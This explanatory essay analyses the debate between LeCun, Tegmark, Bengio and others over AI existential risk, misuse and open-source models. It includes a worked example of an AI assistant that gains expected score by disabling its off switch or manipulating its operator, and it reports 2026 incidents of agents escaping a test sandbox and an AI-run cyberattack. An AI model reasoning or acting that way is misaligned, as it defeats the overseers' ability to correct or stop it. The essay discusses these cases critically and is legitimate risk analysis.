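LeCun's premise was about what people do when they think a machine is unsafe. Some people who think AI is unsafe are building it, which counts against his premise even if he is right that they are wrong about the danger. Many of them would say that somebody else will build it anyway, and that it's better to have careful people in front. That reasoning would apply just as well to a machine that really was unsafe.

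### Orangutans and politicians

In Paris, LeCun described the fear of an AI takeover as "a projection of human nature on machines". He told The Hub that humans care about dominance because evolution made them a social species with a hierarchy, like baboons and chimpanzees. Orangutans, he said, have no desire to dominate. He thought intelligence didn't produce that desire even in humans, since the smartest people are generally not the ones who want to lead. He saw plenty of evidence for this in international politics.

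Von Wendt replied in the comments on his post that humans are in power as the smartest species on Earth, even if the smartest people may not be. Bengio worries about a gap much larger than the differences between people. He says in his FAQ that most humans have similar intellects and can band together against anyone who gets too strong. Orangutans are also a poor example. All three species are critically endangered, largely because people cut down their forests, and hardly any of those people want to dominate orangutans.

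Researchers usually answer LeCun with two more general ideas, one of which is the orthogonality thesis, that intelligence can go with almost any goal. If so, a machine's intelligence alone is no reason to expect it to be kind or power-hungry. LeCun himself argues that intelligence alone doesn't make a machine power-hungry. Von Wendt, in a summary of the debate, lists him as rejecting the thesis on the grounds that intelligence is generally beneficial, but LeCun's hope of building machines that are both superhuman and subservient fits better with accepting it.

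Instrumental goals are a bigger problem for him, because they can give a machine a reason to seek power without any desire for it. Suppose an AI assistant has to finish a report by Friday. It scores 100 points if it succeeds, which it does 90% of the time if it keeps running. There is a 20% chance that its operator will switch it off on Wednesday. Its expected score is

- 0.8 × 0.9 × 100 = 72 points if it leaves the switch alone
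- 0.9 × 100 = 90 points if it disables the switch

The assistant has no survival instinct, but disabling the switch is worth 18 points to it. Disabling the switch would also help if the task were to design a bridge or win at chess, which is why people call such goals convergent. Money, computing power and influence over people are useful for many tasks too.

LeCun would add a guardrail that deducts more than 18 points from the assistant's score for touching the switch. That works if the assistant treats any action with the same effect as touching the switch, such as persuading the operator not to come in on Wednesday. The dispute over objective-driven AI is also about whether builders can write an objective that covers such cases.

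One commenter on von Wendt's post thought the orthogonality thesis and instrumental goals were both almost no evidence of danger. This is a good counter-reply, because even if both ideas are true, they don't give someone who starts out sceptical enough reason to worry. The commenter wrote that if mere possibility were the standard, people should also prepare for infinite computation.

The example above supports part of this. If the chance of a switch-off is 0.1% instead of 20%, the assistant gains less than a tenth of a point by disabling the switch, and a trivial guardrail would stop it. So the strength of its reason to disable the switch depends on the situation. Still, instrumental goals are better evidence of risk than the orthogonality thesis, because they give machines with very different goals similar reasons to act. They don't show how often real systems notice such a reason and act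 on it.

Bengio also doubts that an off switch would be enough. His FAQ lists several obstacles, drawn from work by Oliver Sourbut. A system might gain power too quickly for people to react, or too subtly for them to notice. Software is easy to copy, so there may be no single machine to unplug. People who depend on the system may also not want to lose it, which is probably the most ordinary of these problems and could arise even if the system did nothing to avoid being shut down.

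### The asteroid

LeCun relied on these premises when he compared the risk to that of an asteroid strike. According to Video Highlight, he held that nobody could disprove scenarios in which AI wipes out humanity, but that the risk was negligible. Tegmark asked his opponents how likely they thought superhuman AI was and how they planned to keep it aligned. One of von Wendt's commenters accused Tegmark of reversing the burden of proof.

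LeCun may have meant the asteroid comparison loosely, as an example of a risk nobody worries about. Taken literally, it is an extremely confident claim. Astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids by dating craters and counting asteroids with telescopes, but nobody has comparable data on what happens to planets where superhuman AI is built. Suppose LeCun were 99% sure that his whole argument was right, and that the risk would be only 1% if it was wrong. The total risk would then be at least 1 in 10,000, which is 10,000 times the asteroid figure.

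Bengio's FAQ proposes a way of breaking the question up. He asks people to estimate four probabilities, assuming no major new regulation:

- **A**: within ten years, people know how to build superhuman AI at a price a midsize company can afford.
- **B**: given A, someone deliberately gives such an AI a catastrophic goal.
- **C**: given A, someone instructs it in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned.
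- **D**: if B or C happens, existing defences prevent a catastrophe.

The risk is then roughly

P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × (1 − P(D))

The part in square brackets is the chance that at least one of B and C happens, assuming they are independent. Someone fairly optimistic might put A at 50%, B and C at 1% each, and D at 90%, which gives about 1 in 1,000. With the same A, B and C, the result would match the asteroid's 1 in 100 million only if the defences failed once in a million times.

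The formula includes catastrophes that fall short of extinction, so the existential risk would be lower than the figure it gives. LeCun could also put C far below 1%, because he expects builders to choose good objectives. To call the risk negligible, he would still need a tiny figure for B or near-perfect defences, and his case for those is part of the argument over misuse. He could still be right, but he has to be very sure of several things.

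Bengio also distinguishes "unlikely" from "uncertain". If a scenario is broadly plausible and only its details are unclear, he thinks people should work on the details rather than dismiss it. This is a reasonable answer to LeCun's asteroid comparison, but it doesn't support a high estimate either, so anyone who puts the risk at 10% or more also needs an argument for that number.

### The sandbox in 2026

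In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It was one of several such incidents that year. LeCun told Forlini that he had "zero concerns" about the incidents, which he called "totally preventable", and blamed poor human oversight and system design. He said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do", but the sandboxes were "leaky and horribly designed" because many AI labs don't understand cybersecurity.

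He repeated the point in Seoul on 12 October, this time about AI-related attacks on Korean financial firms. According to 金融界's *图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型* (2026), a report on a Chinese financial news site, he said the companies using the agents lacked security expertise and their sandboxes had holes. He conceded that users can talk language models out of their safety rules and that fine-tuning (further training on desired behaviour) can hardly constrain them completely. He said fixing this would not be simple but was still an engineering problem.

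LeCun can fairly say that his step-by-step picture still fits what happened. The systems that escaped were nowhere near able to take over the world. The failure came early, people found out, and they can now build better sandboxes, much as engineers learned from the Comet. The agents were also language models, which he had called unsafe in 2023, so their behaviour is not direct evidence about machines built to his own design.

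His opponents can fairly say that the sandbox was the safeguard he had named in 2023, and that it failed at one of the best-funded AI companies. Calling the attack preventable doesn't help him much, because his second premise was that engineers would make each system safe before moving on to the next, and here they could have but didn't. Forlini notes that an OpenAI safety researcher also cited poor security knowledge that week but drew the opposite conclusion from LeCun, calling it one of the main reasons AI might do "great harm to the world".

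LeCun's claim that the agents did exactly what people had asked is only partly reassuring. Forlini describes the hack as autonomous, so the agents may have chosen it themselves because it helped with their assigned task. If so, the hack was an instrumental goal. That would weaken the reply that such goals are only theoretical, though it wouldn't make extinction likely.

In Seoul, LeCun said that any system acting in the real or digital world must be able to predict the consequences of its actions (Nam, 2026, *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*). Without that ability, he asked, "how can you make sure" that it will behave safely? He also said that language models can't do this reliably. By his own standard, companies have already released agents they can't be sure are safe.

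LeCun answers that these agents are too limited to threaten humanity. According to *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026), a Korean report on the same event, he said that current AI isn't smart enough to control people and that, with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets. He is probably right about current AI's limits. But that means people are safe from today's agents because the agents are weak, and every developer, including LeCun, is trying to build stronger ones.

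Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, shares some of LeCun's skepticism. In an October interview (Cerf 2026, *Michael I. Jordan on AI*), he called superintelligence a "science-fiction term". Jordan thought many of the worried young people at AI companies were naive and not really engineers, and had never worked anywhere that develops real products with discipline. He offered this as a reason to discount their fears, but it is also a reason to doubt the turbojet comparison, since jets became safe through disciplined engineering.

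Bengio still disagreed with LeCun as of November 2026. CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* reports his worry that society isn't ready for what is coming. The racing also matters to LeCun's argument, because making each system safe before building the next means waiting whenever the safety work falls behind, but in Seoul LeCun opposed calls to slow down.

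## Misuse and open-source AI: the dispute on stage and on X

LeCun's four premises are about machines that go wrong by themselves. He had a separate answer to misuse, one of Tegmark's three routes to catastrophe, in which a machine works perfectly for an owner who wants to kill people.

LeCun told The Hub that the concern about misuse was legitimate but as old as technology, and that people have had countermeasures against bad actors "since day one". He expected good people to have stronger AI than bad actors, because they are "considerably more numerous and well-funded".

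LeCun's evidence came from social networks, which use AI to take down terrorist propaganda, hate speech and violent content. According to Video Highlight, he added on stage that AI was automatically removing a growing share of such content, and that the conspiracy movement QAnon had spread its misinformation without AI.

### When one success is enough

Content moderation is an easy test for defenders, because they can afford to miss some. If a network removes 99% of a million harmful posts, 10,000 stay up and do roughly a hundredth of the damage. Now suppose that 1,000 people each try to wipe out humanity with a superhuman AI, and that defenders have a 99% chance of stopping each one. The chance that at least one succeeds is

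1 − 0.99^1000 ≈ 99.996%

LeCun could say that 1,000 attempts is far too high an estimate, since hardly anyone wants to kill everybody. But even ten attempts would leave a risk of almost 10%.

According to Video Highlight, LeCun conceded on stage that attackers sometimes have the advantage but denied that AI would always favour them. That is reasonable, and software is his best example. In the autumn of 2023 he argued on X that AI useful to attackers is also useful for defending against them. The post, from a Hugging Face collection of his posts, was a comment on someone else's prediction that AI able to find security holes would quickly make software more secure. A company can run such an AI on its own code and fix the holes before any attacker sees the program.

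Greater resources don't guarantee a good defence, though. Suppose defenders have 100 times as much computing power as an attacker but must protect 10,000 systems, while the attacker only has to break into one. If they divide their computing power equally, each system gets a hundredth of what the attacker has. But if all the systems run the same software, one fix protects them all and the defenders regain their 100-to-1 advantage. Defenders are worse off in biology, because a new virus can spread around the world before anyone has tested a vaccine.

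LeCun also doubted that AI would help attackers much. That October, he recalled on X that he had asked Tegmark on stage why Tegmark wasn't worried that "some students in your nuclear physics class could be baby Hitlers". In another post he wrote that a language model might save someone a bit of time finding instructions for a bioweapon, but asked whether that person knew "how to do the hard lab work".

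Both are good points about chatbots. A physics student who wants a bomb still needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which governments guard. But Tegmark was talking about superhuman AI, which he said could hire people, start companies and build robots, according to Video Highlight. A system like that could organise the lab work as well as explain it.

Byrnes raises a different objection in *Munk AI debate*. Good people can defend themselves with powerful AI only if somebody knows how to build powerful AI that is safe to use. LeCun's argument about misuse therefore depends on objective-driven AI, or some other safe design, working.

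LeCun might reply that in that case a terrorist couldn't control his AI either. But a terrorist needs much less control. An AI that ignores its instructions and causes havoc would still suit someone who wants havoc, though it would be useless for guarding a power grid.

### Wikipedia and the downloaded copy

LeCun also argued at the debate for open-source AI, meaning AI whose trained model, and sometimes its code, anyone may download and change. Video Highlight reports that he wanted future systems to be like Wikipedia, with millions of people contributing and checking knowledge, and that he expected a new era of enlightenment to follow. He wrote on X in October that volunteers should supply the human feedback for training open models in the same way, because he thought this was the only way for the models to hold all human knowledge and cultures.

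Tegmark asked how anyone would stop one person from giving an openly available superhuman system a destructive goal. He didn't see how the probability of misuse could stay small once everybody had access.

The Wikipedia comparison doesn't address his point. Wikipedia has one shared copy, so editors can undo vandalism, but someone who downloads a model has a private copy, and nobody else sees what they do to it. A company that runs a closed model on its own computers can refuse requests, watch for abuse and block users. It can't do any of this with a copy on someone else's machine.

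LeCun's own guardrails have the same problem. The system can't remove them by learning, but a person who had downloaded it could delete them.

Openness has safety benefits because independent researchers can inspect an open model and find flaws that its developer missed. In November 2023 LeCun shared a thread by the Stanford computer scientist Percy Liang arguing that open models are critical for AI safety (the thread is preserved in a later batch of posts on Hugging Face). The argument is good for accidental flaws but much weaker against a person who wants the model to be dangerous.

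Openness also complicates the claim that good people will have stronger AI. If the best model is open, terrorists can use it too, so the defenders' advantage has to come from having more computers and people. If the defenders keep a better model to themselves, it probably belongs to a few rich companies or governments, which is the outcome LeCun says he fears most. He can consistently support open models and expect good people to have stronger AI, but then he is relying on defenders to outspend attackers who use the same model.

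*Munk Debate on AI* suggests that a better motion would have been whether researchers should open-source the most advanced models. LeCun and Tegmark would then have had to spend more time on this question.

LeCun worked for Meta, which released its Llama language models for others to download, so he had a possible motive for his view. In *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, von Wendt wondered whether LeCun's optimism was sincere or a result of his job. The Decoder's *Meta-AI chief Yann LeCun fears bleak AI future* suggests that Meta may have wanted Llama to become a standard, as Google's Android did for smartphones, and to make money from services built on it. It adds that LeCun could have chosen his employer and may have started Meta's open-source policy himself. His job doesn't make his arguments wrong, but it is a reason to check them carefully.

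### The argument on X in October 2023

Britain hosted the AI Safety Summit, an international meeting on the risks of advanced AI, on 1 and 2 November 2023. Three days before it opened, on 29 October, Tegmark wrote on X that he would love to hear LeCun "make arguments rather than acronyms". He thanked Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, for realising that the case for existential risk "can't be refuted with snark and corporate lobbying alone". DailyAI reproduces the post.

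LeCun replied the same day that the lobbyists were on the other side. He accused Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, of attempting "regulatory capture", or shaping the rules to keep out competitors. He said Tegmark, Hinton and Bengio were "giving ammunition" to people who wanted to ban open research. He wrote that if the "fearmongering campaigns" succeeded, the result would be a catastrophe in which "a small number of companies will control AI". NBC Chicago's *Google DeepMind boss hits back at Meta AI chief over 'fearmongering' claim* quotes this part of the post.

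The Decoder reports that LeCun expected these companies to come from the United States and China and to endanger democracy and cultural diversity. "This is what keeps me up at night," he wrote. Tangermann's *Godfather of AI Warns That Powerful Companies Are Seizing Control of It* quotes him as saying openness was the only way to make AI reflect "the entirety of human knowledge and culture".

On stage LeCun had presented openness mainly as a benefit, but he now countered his opponents' warnings of catastrophe with his own, about what a few powerful companies might do. In a separate post, he complained that Tegmark treated existential risk and open-source AI as unconnected questions. Tegmark was right that the questions are logically separate, because the harm those companies might do doesn't make a terrorist with superhuman AI any less dangerous. But LeCun was right that governments have to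 consider both, since a law that prevents one danger could increase the other.

The catastrophe LeCun feared was that a few companies would control people's "entire digital diet". A more severe version could even support the motion, because Griffiths's definition of "existential" included irreversible damage to civilisation. If a few companies were the only owners of superhuman AI, they might be able to keep power permanently.

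In a CNBC interview on 31 October, which NBC Chicago carried, Hassabis denied seeking regulatory capture and said he disagreed with most of LeCun's comments. He called misuse by bad actors a question of "proliferation", meaning who gets access to these systems. He wanted to discuss rules early rather than "on the eve of some of these dangerous things happening".

Hinton joined in on the same day. Andrew Ng had told an Australian newspaper that some large technology companies were "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction" because they did not want to compete with open source. Hinton replied on X that he had left Google so that he could "speak freely about the existential threat", which did not fit Ng's theory. According to Business Insider's *AI's most famous leaders are in a huge fight* (2023), LeCun replied that Hinton and Bengio were "inadvertently helping" people who wanted to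 ban open research to protect their business.

LeCun concedes a lot with the word "inadvertently". If Hinton and Bengio mean what they say, lobbying doesn't explain their worry, and LeCun still has to answer their reasons. He was less consistent about the companies. Around this time he wrote that Hassabis, at least, was sincere, but on 31 October he also wrote that "at least" one big technology company was "not lying about AI existential risk".

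People who were not building open models made the charge too. Business Insider also quotes Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging app Signal, who called the belief in existential risk a "quasi-religious ideology" and said Big Tech was using it to promote its products.

Hinton's sharpest reply was to LeCun's argument that good people would have stronger AI. "Let's open source nuclear weapons too to make them safer," he wrote on 31 October, adding that the good guys would always have bigger ones than the bad guys. LeCun had already rejected this comparison in his posts, writing that nuclear weapons are designed to wipe out cities, while AI is designed to amplify human intelligence.

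Tegmark had asked what a user might do, but LeCun answered about what the designers intend. Hinton's joke shows that being better armed doesn't always protect people, but not that AI is as hard to defend against as a nuclear weapon. A bigger nuclear weapon can't stop a smaller one from exploding, whereas a defender's AI might find and fix the security hole that an attacker's AI was about to use.

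In a 1 November post reproduced by DailyAI, LeCun said that regulating products was fine, and even necessary for things like driving assistance. He opposed regulating research and development, particularly through "arbitrary limits on computation levels". This position was more specific than a general defence of openness, but it didn't answer Tegmark's question, because product rules don't cover someone who runs a downloaded model at home and sells nothing.

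### Later exchanges, 2023 to 2026

In November 2023, the argument moved to the European Union's AI Act. Someone on X had accused big technology companies of a "last-second attempt" to exempt language models from the law. LeCun replied that the dispute was between open and closed AI, not between Big Tech and the people. He named Meta, IBM, Hugging Face and the French company Mistral among those on the open side. Since Meta and IBM are large companies, his list shows that companies with money at stake were arguing against strict rules as well as for them.

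Later that month LeCun, Hinton, Ng and Tegmark argued on X about regulation and about whether deep learning understands anything. In *Hinton vs LeCun vs Ng vs Tegmark vs O*, Marcus sided with LeCun on understanding but declared Tegmark the overall winner for his comments on regulation. He wrote that LeCun had no plausible argument on AI risk, "just a hope" that everything would turn out all right. Marcus also noted that Cédric O, a former French minister who joined the argument, now worked for Mistral and seemed to have reversed his position on regulation.

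Around December, LeCun shared a post that called his idea of good AIs protecting people from bad ones "one of our best bets". The post, also on Hugging Face, compared it to Dan Hendrycks's proposed "Leviathan", a collective of good AIs that would stop rogue ones. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, which organised the Statement on AI Risk, so someone who took the risk of extinction seriously had reached a similar idea. The Leviathan still requires good AIs, and Byrnes's objection applies to it too.

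In October 2023, LeCun predicted that closed laboratories would have to open up or fall behind, because people change jobs and ideas spread. Three years later, the strongest public models are still closed, though the best open ones are only some months behind. The gap gives defenders a little time with better AI than most attackers have. This helps his argument about good people, but the defenders get that advantage from the closed companies he criticises.

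In November 2025 Anthropic reported a large cyberattack that AI had carried out with almost no human oversight. US Senator Chris Murphy called for tougher regulation. The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture* reports that LeCun accused companies like Anthropic of using questionable studies to frighten people into accepting rules that would shut out open models.

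The case partly supports each side. The attackers used Claude, Anthropic's closed model, so keeping the model closed did not prevent misuse. But Anthropic could see what was happening on its systems and ban the accounts, which no developer can do when someone else runs a downloaded copy.

The evidence for the lobbying charge is mixed. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Is the AI doomsday narrative the product of a Big Tech* thought Altman's actions were consistent with hyping the risk to get funding for OpenAI and then playing it down once abandoning safety became more profitable, but doubted that this was true of most people who warn about AI. In 2024 OpenAI and Google opposed SB 1047, a Californian safety bill for the largest models, as did Meta. Companies spreading fear to get regulation would more likely have supported the bill. The fear could still be justified even if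 some companies exploit it, just as burglar alarm companies profit from a real risk of burglary.

LeCun was still defending open-source AI in his 2026 keynote at UN Open Source Week. Belshaw (2026), in *On the importance of Open Source AI*, summarises him as saying that fears around AI are exaggerated, probably so that regulation will destroy open-source alternatives. LeCun had left Meta by then, so his job there cannot fully explain his position.
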